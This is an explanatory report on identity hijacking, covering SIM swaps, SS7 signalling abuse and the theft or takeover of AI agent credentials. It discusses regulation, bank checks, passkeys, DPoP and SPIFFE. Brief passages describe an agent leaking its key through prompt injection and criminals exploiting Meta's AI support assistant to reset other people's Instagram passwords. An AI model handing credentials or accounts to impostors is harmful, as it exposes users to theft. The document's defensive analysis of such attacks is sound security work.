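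SIM-swap complaints in the United States have fallen since 2022, and losses have fallen faster. The early figures in the table come from the FBI's *Criminals Increasing SIM Swap Schemes to Steal Millions of Dollars*, and the 2022 figures come from ASIS International's *What is SIM Swapping?*, which quotes FBI data. The rest come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints the public submits to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The last column gives the average loss per complaint.

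| Period | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 (three years) | 320 | About $12 million | About $38,000 |
| 2021 | 1,611 | Over $68 million | About $42,000 |
| 2022 | 2,026 | Over $72 million | About $36,000 |
| 2023 | 1,075 | $48.8 million | About $45,000 |
| 2024 | 982 | $26.0 million | About $26,000 |
| 2025 | 971 | $17.4 million | About $18,000 |

The decline had two phases. Complaints fell by almost half between 2022 and 2023, while the average loss rose. Since then, complaints have barely changed, but the average loss has fallen by 60 percent. Better checks at phone companies would mainly reduce the number of victims. A lower loss per victim is more consistent with banks and cryptocurrency exchanges stopping payments faster, although a few very large thefts can also distort an average based on about a thousand cases.

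These figures are probably much too low. Victims have to know that the complaint centre exists and file a complaint. Each complaint is assigned only one crime type, so a SIM swap that led to identity theft may be counted only as identity theft. The FBI also defines a SIM swap as tricking a phone company, which may not cover bribing its staff. The report separately lists about 4,700 complaints of account takeover, with losses of $359.7 million. If a twentieth of that money was stolen using hijacked phone numbers and isn't already in the SIM-swap category, SIM-swap losses should be about twice the reported total.

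Carriers are better placed to count fraudulent SIM swaps because they handle the requests and the complaints. EPIC, an American privacy group, asked the FCC to make carriers report fraud incidents.

British figures show the opposite trend. Cifas, a non-profit whose nearly 800 member organisations share fraud data, reports in *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) that unauthorised SIM swaps rose by 402 percent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) reports 4,109 cases, which implies only about 820 a year earlier. The 4,109 cases are about 10 percent of the nearly 40,000 account takeovers. The magazine mistakenly calls them 10 percent of all filings, but Cifas recorded more than 220,000 cases of all kinds.

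Some of the fivefold rise in a year may come from changes in reporting. Companies, rather than victims, file these cases, so one large operator that starts recording SIM swaps more thoroughly could greatly increase a small total. The head of Cifas mentions greater reporting as one reason that organisations now have a clearer picture of fraud. However, Cavaglieri notes that the number had already risen 38 percent in 2025, and found that most criminals now request the swap online instead of phoning or visiting a shop. British SIM-swap fraud is very likely growing, though perhaps not fivefold.

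### Rules for phone companies

The FCC (2023) adopted rules that closely match the Princeton findings. Carriers must authenticate customers securely before changing a SIM or releasing a number, and must notify them immediately of any such request. They also need procedures for failed attempts, which would address the unlimited retries. According to the National Law Review, they must prevent employees who take calls from seeing account information until the caller is authenticated, and must keep records of SIM changes for at least three years. *Delay of New US Rules to Prevent SIM Swap and Port-Out Frauds*, an article on the telecoms industry site Commsrisk, adds that customers must be able to block SIM changes and number transfers.

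The FCC wanted most of these rules in place by July 8, 2024. But some required carriers to collect information, and under the Paperwork Reduction Act the White House budget office has to review such requirements before they take effect. Trade associations asked for a delay until either March 10, 2025 or the end of the review. American Legal Blogger's *FCC Grants Partial Waiver of SIM Swap Port Out Fraud Compliance Deadlines* (2024) reports that the agency granted the request only in part. It rejected the March date but, as Commsrisk explains, postponed all of the obligations until the review was complete, without setting a new date.

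The FCC's rules can't explain the large drop in American complaints between 2022 and 2023, because no carrier had to comply with them yet. Carriers may have acted early because the FCC had announced its intentions in 2021, but they also had other reasons to act, including bad publicity and customer lawsuits. Repeating the Princeton experiment would test the rules much better than complaint figures do, because researchers would know about every attempt, including failed ones.

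The British cases suggest that notifying customers does little good unless someone can act on the reply. Beth questioned her notification without success. A woman named Joanne called Vodafone as soon as she saw a message thanking her for requesting a SIM swap, but Cavaglieri reports that she waited ten days to get her number back. Meanwhile, the thieves intercepted security codes from her bank and email provider. A third victim, Ian, told a caller from "the Vodafone fraud department" that he hadn't asked for a swap, but it went through anyway. Notification would work better if the operator delayed the swap long enough to hear from the customer. Lee and colleagues suggested a 24-hour delay when a caller has failed authentication.

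Ian's case also shows a weakness in some of the stronger checks. Criminals had already got into his email, so they could receive the code for resetting his Vodafone password. A code sent by email is only as safe as the email account, and many people protect their email with codes sent to their phone number. A criminal who controls either the email or the phone account can then use it to get into the other.

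Since April 2020, Australia has required a company taking over a number from another operator to do an extra identity check before the number moves, for instance by sending a code to the phone that currently uses it. A thief who doesn't have the phone fails that check. The rule covered only transfers between companies, so the thief could still ask the victim's own operator for a replacement SIM. In 2022, the Australian regulator began requiring stronger authentication for SIM swaps and other high-risk requests.

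That sequence matters for judging the first rule's effect. A fall in unauthorised transfers between companies would be a success, but it would overstate the benefit to customers if some thieves had switched to SIM swaps, so an evaluation has to count both. It also has to examine how operators treat people who really have lost their phones. These customers can't receive the code and need another way to identify themselves, which brings back the weak check if the operator makes it too easy.

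### Telling the bank

Another approach is to make successful swaps less profitable. Before a bank sends a code or approves a large payment, it automatically checks with the phone operator whether the customer's SIM has changed recently. If it has, the bank can hold the payment or confirm the customer's identity some other way.

Banks and operators in several African countries, including Mozambique, adopted such checks in the 2010s, when many people there were already banking by phone. According to 2019 reports from Mozambique, the fraud fell almost to zero at banks that used the system. Those reports came largely from people who helped run it, but the mechanism is persuasive because it doesn't depend on an employee spotting a liar. The operator's system records when the SIM changed, whether the thief used a forged document, a bribe or a convincing story.

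The GSMA, the mobile industry's international trade body, launched a programme in 2023 to offer this check and others through standard interfaces, so a bank no longer needs a separate technical design for each operator. The bank can send a phone number and a time period and get back a yes or no, which reveals less about the customer than a full account record would.

A recent SIM change isn't strong evidence of theft, though, since most people who change SIMs are honest. Suppose 200,000 of an operator's customers change SIMs in a month and 100 of those changes are fraudulent. If banks froze every one of those customers' accounts, they would inconvenience 1,999 honest people for each victim they protected. Banks get better results by combining a recent SIM change with other warning signs, such as a large payment to someone the customer has never paid before.

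The length of the waiting period also matters. A bank that checks only for swaps in the past 24 hours will miss a thief who waits until the second day, if the victim hasn't recovered the number by then. Joanne's ten-day wait suggests that some victims would need a much longer period. The check also protects only accounts at companies that use it, so a thief can instead target an email provider or cryptocurrency exchange that doesn't.

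### Locks, and a large claim from T-Mobile

An account lock lets customers tell the operator to refuse any SIM change or transfer until they remove the lock. In September 2019, Lee and colleagues asked all five carriers what extra protection they could offer prepaid customers, and none had any. T-Mobile had an option that made it harder to move a number to another company, but it wasn't available on prepaid accounts and didn't prevent SIM swaps.

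T-Mobile now offers locks against both and claims the most dramatic success. It says successful SIM-swap attacks on its customers have fallen by more than 99 percent since 2022, according to EconoTimes' *T-Mobile Reports More Than 99% Fewer Successful Customer SIM-Swap Attacks* (November 2026). The company credits identity checks as well as the locks. It also reports a drop of more than 99 percent in compromised employee credentials, which may have been just as important, because a criminal who can log in as an employee doesn't have to deceive anyone on the phone.

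The claim is roughly compatible with the national figures. If T-Mobile's customers had made a third of the complaints in 2022, nearly eliminating them would account for about 670 of the drop of 1,055 between 2022 and 2025. But the company counts its own failures and decides what qualifies as a successful attack, so its total would omit any swap it never recognised as fraudulent. The figure also reflects several measures introduced over the same period, so we can't tell from it how much the locks contributed.

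Operators need some way to remove a lock for a customer who has lost her phone and forgotten her PIN. If staff can do so after asking for a date of birth, the lock adds little protection. Locks also protect only people who turn them on, unless the operator makes them the default.

### Taking the phone number out of the login

Websites can avoid the problem by not using phone numbers as proof of identity. In 2016, NIST proposed that organisations move away from text-message codes. Lee and colleagues recount that NIST softened its position a year later and classified the codes as "restricted", meaning they are allowed but carry known risks.

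*Passkeys* are the main replacement. When a user sets one up, her phone or computer creates a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeps one secret and gives the other to the website. At each login, the website sends a new random challenge, the device signs it with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with its own key. The SIM also uses challenge-response, but with a passkey the website doesn't hold a copy of the secret, so a thief who breaks into its database can't use what he finds to log in. The device also uses each passkey only with the website it belongs to, which protects users who follow a link to a convincing imitation.

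A thief who carries out a SIM swap can receive every text message meant for the victim, but he doesn't get her passkey, which is still on her device. Cavaglieri recommends passkeys for this reason, while noting that codes sent by text are better than no second check. Authenticator apps also resist SIM swaps because they generate codes on the device itself, though a fake website can still trick someone into typing in a code.

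Passkeys protect against SIM swaps by design, so the protection doesn't depend on a phone company's statistics or on how well its staff follow their training. But it applies only if the passkey is the only way into the account. Ten of the websites that Lee and colleagues tested recommended a secure method and then suggested a text message or a personal question as a backup. A website that adds passkeys but still resets accounts by text leaves its users exposed to SIM swaps. If it removes the text-message option, it needs another way to help people who lose their devices. Many passkeys also sync between devices through an account with Apple, Google or another provider, and anyone who recovers that account may also be able to recover the passkeys.

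## How could an AI agent's identity be copied or taken over?

Thieves can copy an AI agent's credential, as cloners did with phones, or take over its identity by getting someone to issue them a new credential, as SIM swappers do with phone numbers. In 2025, an intruder copied tokens from one AI chatbot company and used them to enter the customer databases of hundreds of other companies. The public cases of takeover mostly involve people's accounts, but AI tools have played a part in those too.

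### Why an API key resembles an ESN

An agent that uses an API key sends the key with every request. The service looks up the key's account, carries out the request and bills that account. An ordinary OAuth access token works similarly, although it usually expires and may permit only certain actions. Neither credential helps the service distinguish the agent from someone else who has a copy of the credential. Early phone networks had the same problem with the ESN and MIN. API keys are the closer match to those numbers because many keys stay valid until someone cancels them.

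Early mobile phones broadcast their identifying numbers to anyone with a receiver, but agents normally send credentials over encrypted connections. Thieves therefore look for stored copies in source code, configuration files, support tickets and the databases of companies that connect one online service to another. Those databases are the most valuable because a single break-in can yield credentials for hundreds of customers.

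The name a program gives itself is weaker still. Programs that fetch web pages usually send a short label, called a *user agent*, which might give a browser's name and version, but the programmer can set it to anything. A website that admits an AI agent because of its label has accepted an identifier without a credential.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. To keep track of those visitors, it connects to the company's customer database, which often runs on Salesforce software. Drift therefore held OAuth tokens for these databases, and in 2025 an intruder stole the tokens.

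Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the security page of the company that owns Drift, reports that the security firm Mandiant found an intruder had access to the company's source code account on GitHub between March and June 2025 and downloaded material from it. The intruder then got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the customers' tokens.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder used the tokens from August 8 until at least August 18 to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce databases. Other tokens gave access to email in a very small number of Google accounts. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens. According to The Record's *Salesloft*, Larsen later told a reporter that Google knew of at least 700 victims.

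The internet company Cloudflare (2025) reported that the intruder first entered its Salesforce database on August 12 and spent several days working out what it contained. On August 17, the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of the theft on August 23, three days after the tokens had stopped working.

Some customers had pasted their own credentials into those support cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it saw no sign of misuse. Larsen and colleagues think the campaign's main purpose was to collect such credentials, because the intruder searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud access keys. A cloned phone, by contrast, gave the thief free calls and some anonymity but didn't contain other people's phone identities.

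The stolen tokens were genuine, so the intruder didn't have to defeat Salesforce's authentication. But Drift's real traffic came from a known list of internet addresses, and Salesloft told its customers to treat a successful connection from any other address as suspicious. If the databases had enforced that list, they would have refused the stolen tokens unless the intruder worked through Drift's own systems. Such a rule resembles the radio fingerprinting that protected early phones, because it checks something that a thief doesn't get by copying the credential. The software names attached to requests were less reliable, since some of the intruder's requests carried the name of Salesforce's own command-line tool.

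### Other people's AI bills

In the 1990s, phone cloners sold long-distance calls charged to other people's accounts. The modern equivalent is *LLMjacking*, in which criminals run large language models on someone else's account. It has cost some organisations as much as $1 million in cloud charges, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026).

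On October 16, 2026, an intruder reached an old system at OpenCode, which makes an AI coding agent. OpenCode also runs Console, an optional service where a team can store its keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google so that members can use the models without seeing the keys. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that the breach affected 1.4 percent of Console's users. One user reported $449 in charges on two keys, and another reported losing $1,700. OpenCode has said only that the keys may have been exposed, so only the users' reports link these charges to the breach.

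Console let its customers set a budget, but the budget applied only to requests that passed through Console. A thief with a copy of the key could avoid the limit by sending requests directly to the AI provider. Deleting the key from Console didn't stop the thief, because the key still worked until the owner canceled it with the provider.

Several other companies that hold their customers' AI credentials reported breaches in 2026:

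- In May, Braintrust, which sells tools for testing AI applications, had one customer affected and three others with suspicious jumps in their AI usage, as SecurityWeek reported.
- In October, thieves took customers' secrets from the AI infrastructure company Fireworks. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, adds that the damage reached some customers of Notion, a software company that used Fireworks.
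- On October 30, the hosting company Northflank told customers to assume that attackers had decrypted all the settings they stored with it, and said some had reported misuse of their AI keys, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026).

In *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, Arghire (2026) connects the autumn's breaches with a wider effort by hackers to collect AI access tokens. A team that shares one key by email or chat will soon lose track of who has it. Services like Console solve this problem, but they also gather many customers' keys in one place.

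Attackers can also use one stolen key to steal other credentials. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes a leaked master key for LiteLLM, software that connects applications to many AI providers through one gateway. Attackers used the key, which nobody had revoked, to steal GitHub tokens. They then published a malicious software package that stole credentials from people who installed it.

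These reports show that the problem is serious, but not how common it is. OpenCode's 1.4 percent is the share of one product's users affected by one breach, and the company hasn't said how many people that is. Fireworks mentioned only a "limited number" of accounts. To find out what proportion of agents run on exposed or shared keys, researchers would have to examine a broad sample of agents, including those whose operators have never noticed a theft.

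### Tying a token to a key

Later phones had to prove that they held a secret key, and OAuth has a comparable option called *DPoP*, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published it in 2023. DPoP uses a pair of linked keys, as passkeys do. If the travel company's agent from the Lisbon example used it with the airline, it would work like this:

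1. The agent's software creates a private key, which it keeps to itself, and a matching public key, which anyone may see.
2. The software asks the airline's authorization server, the computer that issues tokens, for an access token. It includes the public key and a short statement signed with the private key.
3. The server checks the signature and issues a token containing a fingerprint of the public key, which is a short code computed from it.
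4. Each time the agent uses the token, its software signs a new statement. The statement includes the type of request, the web address it is going to, the time and a serial number that the software has never used before.
5. The airline's booking system checks the signature and compares the public key with the fingerprint in the token. It rejects any statement that is too old or belongs to a different request.

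A thief who finds the token in a log file can't produce the signature in step 4. If he captures a complete request, the signed statement in it works only for one address and a short time, and a booking system that stores serial numbers will reject it if it has already been used. The airline can also give the agent a fresh number to sign, which makes the exchange a form of challenge-response.

*Mutual TLS* does much the same thing at the level of the connection. TLS is the encryption that protects ordinary web browsing, where normally only the website has to prove its identity. In mutual TLS, the agent's software also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the certificate in the token, and the airline accepts the token only over a connection that used that certificate. This suits companies that control both ends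 of the connection, but it is more awkward on the open internet, where a request often passes through an intermediary that ends one encrypted connection and starts another.

Neither method helps much unless the relying party requires it. An airline that accepts both bound and unbound tokens must still guard against theft of the unbound ones, just as phone operators had to protect old handsets for years after better ones went on sale.

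DPoP also leaves a gap when a token is issued. It ties the token to whoever requested it, so the server must first decide whether the requester is really the agent. Many applications identify themselves to the server with a fixed secret, which is another bearer credential. A thief who copies that secret can request a token bound to the thief's own key. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers have used AI agents to search GitHub for such secrets and to act inside the organisations that exposed them. Applications can avoid the problem by identifying themselves with a signature or a certificate instead.

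OAuth also has a counterpart to the call counter that exposed cloned phones. An agent may hold a *refresh token*, a longer-lasting credential that it exchanges for new access tokens. Some servers replace the refresh token at every exchange. If an old one is used again, two copies are probably in use. The server can't determine which copy belongs to the thief, so it cancels the current token, and the agent operator has to authorize the agent again. A network failure during an exchange can cause a false alarm, because the agent may never receive the replacement and try the old token again.

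### Short-lived identities and locked-up keys

An agent's software must prove its identity before it can get any of these tokens. If the operator gives it a permanent password for this, attackers can steal that password. SPIFFE, one of the standards NIST is considering for agents, avoids the need for a permanent password by identifying a program from where and how it is running.

In SPIRE, the software that implements SPIFFE, an administrator writes a rule that might give the name "booking agent" to a particular program when it runs under a particular account on the travel company's machines. A central server checks that a machine is genuine, for instance by verifying it with the cloud provider. When a program on that machine requests an identity, a helper program gets details about it from the operating system. If the details match the rule, the requesting program receives a certificate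 and a private key. The certificate lasts an hour by default, and the helper replaces it automatically before it expires.

The operator no longer has to put a permanent secret in the agent's code or settings, from which it might end up on GitHub. A thief who copies the certificate and key can use them only until the certificate expires. SPIFFE can also issue identities as tokens, which are easier to pass along but are bearer credentials, meaning anyone who holds one can use it, so they need to expire even sooner.

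If the rule covers every running instance of the booking agent, they all get the same name, and the airline can't use it to identify the faulty one. The check examines the program but not the instructions the model is following.

Hardware can protect keys better. Many computers contain a security chip that creates a private key and signs with it but cannot export it, so a thief who copies every file on the machine still doesn't get the key. Cloud companies rent out access to similar devices. A SIM card protects its key in much the same way.

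But a thief who controls the machine itself can get signatures from the chip the same way the agent's software does, without copying anything. The table compares what he can do in each case.

| Agent's credential | Thief copies only the token or certificate | Thief copies all the files and memory | Thief controls the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Can use it until someone revokes it | Same | Same |
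| Bound token, with its key in a file | Can't use it | Can use it elsewhere until it expires or someone revokes it | Can use it and request more |
| One-hour SPIFFE certificate | Can't use it without the key | Can use it elsewhere for up to an hour | Can get new ones while he has access |
| Bound token, with its key in hardware | Can't use it | Can't use it elsewhere | Can use it while he has access |

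Keeping keys in hardware can't prevent the misuse in the last column, but the thief loses the identity when the operator removes him from the machine. That would have been an improvement in the Drift case. Binding tokens to keys in ordinary files might not have helped, because the intruder was already inside the cloud systems where Drift kept its tokens and might have found the keys there too. If the keys had been in hardware, the intruder would have had to send every request through Drift's systems, where Salesloft would have had a better chance of noticing the requests and could have stopped them.

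Unlike a phone, an AI agent may also reveal its key in response to a prompt injection if the software puts the key into the text that the model reads. The operator can prevent this by keeping credentials in the ordinary software around the model, so that the model can request actions without seeing the credentials. A prompt injection could still misdirect the agent.

### Who can issue a replacement?

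Keys expire, machines fail and staff leave, so somebody must be able to give an agent a new credential. Usually several people can do this, and they may work for different companies. The table lists four of them.

| Who can re-issue the identity | What they control | What an impostor could do in their place |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the cloud account | The machines and the service that issues keys | Run another program under the agent's name |
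| Help desk | Password resets for the agent operator's staff | Get the login of an employee who manages the agent |
| Holder of the internet domain | The operator's web and email addresses | Receive reset links and publish false information at the operator's address |
| Publisher of the agent's keys | The list of public keys that relying parties trust | Add a key of their own |

The agent's real security depends mostly on the weakest of these routes. Suppose a thief's chance of success in a given year is 0.1 percent through the cloud account, 0.1 percent through the published keys, 0.5 percent through the domain and 5 percent through the help desk. If these chances are independent, the probability that the agent's identity stays safe all year is

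0.999 × 0.999 × 0.995 × 0.95 ≈ 0.943

so the total risk is about 5.7 percent. Making the cloud account, the domain and the published keys perfectly secure would lower it only to 5 percent. Halving the risk at the help desk would lower it to about 3.2 percent. An operator that spends its whole budget on hardware keys has bought very little if the help desk will still reset an administrator's password for anyone who sounds convincing.

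In practice, one route can lead to another, which makes the problem worse. The owner of a cloud account may recover a lost password by email, the email depends on the domain, and the company that registered the domain has its own help desk. A thief could also hijack the phone number of the woman who booked the Lisbon trip, use it to get into her account at the travel company, and give her agent instructions. The agent's own credentials would be intact, so the airline would see nothing wrong.

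A 2026 breach at the web hosting company Vercel shows how far such a chain can extend. A Vercel employee used an AI tool made by another company, Context.ai. Trend Micro, a security company, traces the start of the chain to about February, when malware on a Context.ai employee's computer stole passwords and tokens. An attacker who had compromised Context.ai took over the Vercel employee's Google work account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker reached internal systems and read settings that some customers had stored, which could include API keys and database passwords. Vercel disclosed the breach in April.

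Vercel's customers could not have prevented any of those steps, but they could limit what the attacker found at the end. Vercel let them mark a setting as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading it back later, and the attacker got the settings they hadn't marked.

### When the help desk is an AI agent

In March 2026, Meta introduced an AI support assistant that could handle account problems from start to finish, including resetting passwords. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* says Meta designed it to replace human support staff for routine recoveries. By the end of May, criminals had used it to take over Instagram accounts, including the Obama White House's dormant account.

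Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains a security failure in the company's assistant. A user who was locked out could ask the assistant to email a password-reset link. The system should have checked that the email address belonged to the account, but it didn't, so it sent links for other people's accounts to whoever asked. Meta discovered this on May 31, turned the assistant off the same day and cancelled the outstanding links. Some users reported losing accounts two days later, after Meta had said the problem was fixed.

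The attacks began around April 17, and Meta notified 20,225 people, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, which cites a filing in Maine. That is roughly 20 times the number of SIM-swap complaints the FBI received in 2025, although many SIM-swap victims never complain. The number of stolen accounts may be somewhat lower, because Meta told Nebraska that its count of 37 users there was an upper limit. Some of those users may have reset their own passwords.

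Accounts differ on the AI's role. *This week in security* describes hackers tricking a chatbot, while Meta insists that the assistant "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in separate code. Meta has an obvious interest in defending its product, but its explanation is plausible and leads to a more useful remedy, which is to have ordinary software compare the email address with the one on file. Such software can run the check the same way every time, whatever the user says. Making the chatbot more suspicious would be a poor substitute. Princeton's researchers found a similar gap at phone companies, whose systems let staff complete a SIM swap without recording a successful check.

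A mistake can also be exploited more often when the help desk is automated. A caller who finds a careless employee may get someone stricter next time, and each attempt takes a phone call. If software has the same flaw in every conversation, anyone who learns of it can use it repeatedly until the company notices, which took about six weeks in this case.

If an account's owner had turned on two-factor authentication, a thief who had reset the password still couldn't log in, because the assistant's reset didn't remove the second check. Agent operators could likewise require a second approval that the support tool can't give, such as a signature from an administrator's own hardware key.

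### Rules for replacing a credential

Telecom experience suggests that relying parties should know when someone has re-issued an agent's identity. Some banks already check for a recent SIM change. Similarly, an airline could ask the travel company's identity service when it last recovered the agent's identity, or the service could include that date in each token.

A simple notice of every change wouldn't work for agents, however. Most people change SIMs every few years, but an agent with a SPIFFE certificate gets a new one every hour or so, and the airline would soon ignore the messages. The useful distinction is between renewal and recovery. In a renewal, the software uses a valid old key to ask for a new one, which shows continuity. In a recovery, the old key is missing and the operator has relied on some other evidence, such as an employee's word. Only the second resembles a SIM swap.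 (A thief who has copied the old key can also renew it, so continuity doesn't rule out theft.)

After a recovery, the airline could delay actions that are hard to undo. It might let the agent search for flights and hold seats immediately, but wait a day before sending a refund to a new card. For agents that do urgent work, such as blocking an attack on a company's network, a second person's approval would be a better safeguard than a delay.

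The agent operator and the principal should also hear about the recovery request, through a channel that the requester couldn't have just changed. As with SIM swaps, they need a delay before the recovery takes effect and a quick way to cancel it.

No agent standard appears to require notifying relying parties or imposing a delay after recovery. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues is a request for ideas and sets no rules. Systems could use SCIM, one of the standards it lists, to notify each other of a change. The Model Context Protocol relies on OAuth and OpenID Connect for authentication and delegation, and neither imposes a waiting period. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has also defined a standard message for reporting a credential change, but companies can choose whether to send it and how to respond to it. For now, an agent operator that wants these protections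 has to arrange them with each service its agents use.

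## Why do phone networks accept false signalling messages from one another?

Roaming works only if phone networks act on messages from networks abroad. When the woman from Ohio lands in Lisbon, the Portuguese network sends her home network a message that she has arrived. The home network updates her location and directs her calls and texts to Portugal. Each network also has to answer some of the other's requests for information about her. On 2G and 3G networks, these signalling messages use SS7.

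SS7 dates from 1975 and has changed little since, according to a statement by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in *Global Titles and Mobile Network Security* (2025), a decision by the UK telecoms regulator, Ofcom. In 1975, many countries had a single national phone company, and SS7's designers assumed that every company connected to it would be trustworthy. Each message includes the sender's address, but the receiving network cannot verify it. *Bad Connection* (Miller and Lange, 2026), a report from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, adds that SS7 neither encrypts messages nor reveals whether someone has altered them. More than a thousand operators now exchange messages over SS7, and many other companies buy access.

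The challenge-response check on the SIM doesn't stop false signalling messages, because before 5G the home network relied on the visited network to carry it out. A company can therefore claim to be serving a phone it has never contacted.

An operator can't refuse every message it can't verify, because its customers would lose service abroad. Adding signatures to SS7 would mean changing equipment worldwide, and the NCSC considered a change to the standard impractical.

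### What a false message can do

Networks track where phones are, so someone who poses as a foreign operator can locate a phone's owner. False messages can also divert calls and texts, cut off a customer's service or, more rarely, disrupt a whole network.

Thieves can steal security codes by diverting a victim's texts, just as they can with a SIM swap. But a bank that checks for a recent SIM change would not detect the diversion, because the victim's number stays linked to her own SIM.

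Ofcom cites press investigations into serious cases. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, linked false messages to the extraction of location data from a journalist's phone in Mexico. The journalist was murdered the next day, though the timing doesn't prove that the killers had the data. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that a surveillance company used addresses from the Channel Islands and elsewhere to try to find Princess Latifa, who was fleeing her father, the ruler of Dubai. EPIC quotes an official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, who had seen apparently reliable reports of attackers using SS7 and Diameter to monitor calls and texts and to deliver spyware.

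Most people are unlikely to be targets of location tracking. According to Citizen Lab's *Bad Connection FAQ* (2026), the campaigns typically target high-profile people, and the researchers have found no case of an ordinary user being tracked. Thieves who want security codes can target a wider range of people.

### Renting out a network's address

A Global Title is an address, made from a phone number, that identifies the sender of an SS7 message. Global Titles made from British numbers begin with +44. Some operators have leased their Global Titles to other companies, which can then use them to send messages to networks around the world.

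Many of these companies have ordinary reasons for wanting a lease. Some run mobile brands on another company's radio network, and some send appointment reminders or security codes by text. Others look up information about phone numbers, including whether a number's SIM has recently changed.

But a message sent under a lease carries the operator's address, so it appears to come from an established British phone company, and the receiving network can't identify the actual sender. The lessee acts with the operator's authority, much as an AI agent acts with its principal's, and may sublease the address to someone else. Under some leases, the messages haven't passed through the operator's own network, so the operator couldn't monitor them.

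Ofcom calls this a market failure. The operator collects the rent, while the harm usually falls on another network's customers.

Ofcom commissioned a report from Enea, a company that sells signalling firewalls, which filter incoming messages. Enea examined traffic at its firewalls between January 2020 and February 2024 and associated thousands of +44 addresses with malicious messages. By Enea's own scoring, +44 was the sixth most threatening country code in the world. It ranked third on a broader measure that also counts harmless messages, such as those from misconfigured equipment.

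Enea has a commercial interest in finding threats, and its report to Ofcom is unpublished. But Ofcom checked part of it by requiring operators to disclose their leases and comparing the disclosures with 64 examples of suspicious addresses, or groups of addresses, that Enea had supplied. Eight operators in the UK and its island dependencies had 81 leasing arrangements with outside companies, and the four largest lessors accounted for 91 percent of those arrangements.

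| Origin of the addresses | Approximate share of Enea's examples | Would a UK leasing ban help? |
|---|---|---|
| Operators that had disclosed leases | 40% | Yes, if the operator is in the UK |
| UK operators that had said they didn't lease | 30% | Only if they were leasing after all |
| Numbers that Ofcom had withdrawn from operators | 25% | No, since existing rules already forbade their use |

Leasing was therefore a large part of the problem, but perhaps not most of it. The operators in the second row may have sent the malicious messages themselves, perhaps as a service for a customer.

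The industry had already tried to regulate itself. In March 2023, its trade body, the GSMA, published a code of conduct that strongly recommended against leasing. Operators that still leased were supposed to vet their lessees, route the lessees' messages through their own networks and block any message that the lessee's stated business didn't require. Two years later, no lessor had signed up to the code, and none of the eight lessors Ofcom questioned had fully implemented it.

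Better compliance might not have been enough. Enea linked the four largest lessors to malicious messages, including the one that appeared to have the most thorough controls. A company can misuse the same kinds of message it needs for its legitimate business, and the operator may not notice.

### Britain bans the leases

On April 22, 2025, Ofcom banned new leases and gave operators until April 22, 2026 to end existing ones. It allowed until October 22, 2026 for two uses that were technically difficult to move to other arrangements. It expected only limited harm to legitimate businesses because most could find alternatives.

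Commsrisk notes that Ofcom allowed far fewer exemptions than the GSMA's code. Ofcom refused to exempt even leases whose messages pass through the operator's own network, because these are safe only if the operator has strong controls.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the ban's effect. A good study would compare malicious traffic from +44 addresses before and after the deadlines, and also count traffic from other countries' addresses in case attackers had switched to them. Firewall companies such as Enea already have much of the data.

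Some of the abuse seems likely to move elsewhere, because attackers can still get +44 addresses. Operators in Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man use British phone numbers, but Ofcom has no power over how they use them. Jersey's regulator wrote in September 2024 that it was inclined to follow Ofcom, and Guernsey's proposed its own ban in January 2025. Yet on April 22, 2026, the day most UK leases had to end, the Channel Islands operator Sure was still leasing signalling services to "a small number of specialist providers", according to its letter to the Citizen Lab, *Enquiry regarding Diameter protocol signalling* (2026). Commsrisk's *UK Sets Precedent for Other Countries by Banning Global Title Leasing* also raises the question of whether regulators in other countries will follow Ofcom.

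Attackers can also break into an operator instead of obtaining a lease. *Enea identifies SilentAir spying on Asian mobile operators* (Daws, 2026) reports that a previously unknown group used compromised equipment inside Asian phone companies to intercept selected customers' texts, including security codes. Enea's *The Enemy Within. Tracking LIMINAL PANDA and SilentAir through Mobile Networks* (2026) covers that group and Liminal Panda, which Miller and Lange describe as a China-linked espionage group known for breaking into phone networks.

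### Two tracking campaigns

The Citizen Lab's investigation began in late 2024 with unusual entries in firewall logs. On November 25, someone had spent almost four hours trying to locate one customer of a Middle Eastern operator. The operator described the customer as a "VVIP" and a well-known company executive. More than 50 requests arrived under the names of eleven operators in nine countries, some through SS7 and others through Diameter.

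Miller and Lange found a second campaign in early 2025. On February 11, an attacker asked a network for a phone's location and then sent the phone a hidden text message designed to make the SIM card report its location without alerting the user. When that failed, the attacker switched to Diameter.

The names on the messages were unreliable, so the researchers had to trace them by other means:

1. They searched for kinds of request that are common in surveillance, and for bursts of requests about the same person from several operators.
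2. They looked for signs that one system had produced the messages. Unrelated operators number their messages independently, but some of these had nearly consecutive numbers.
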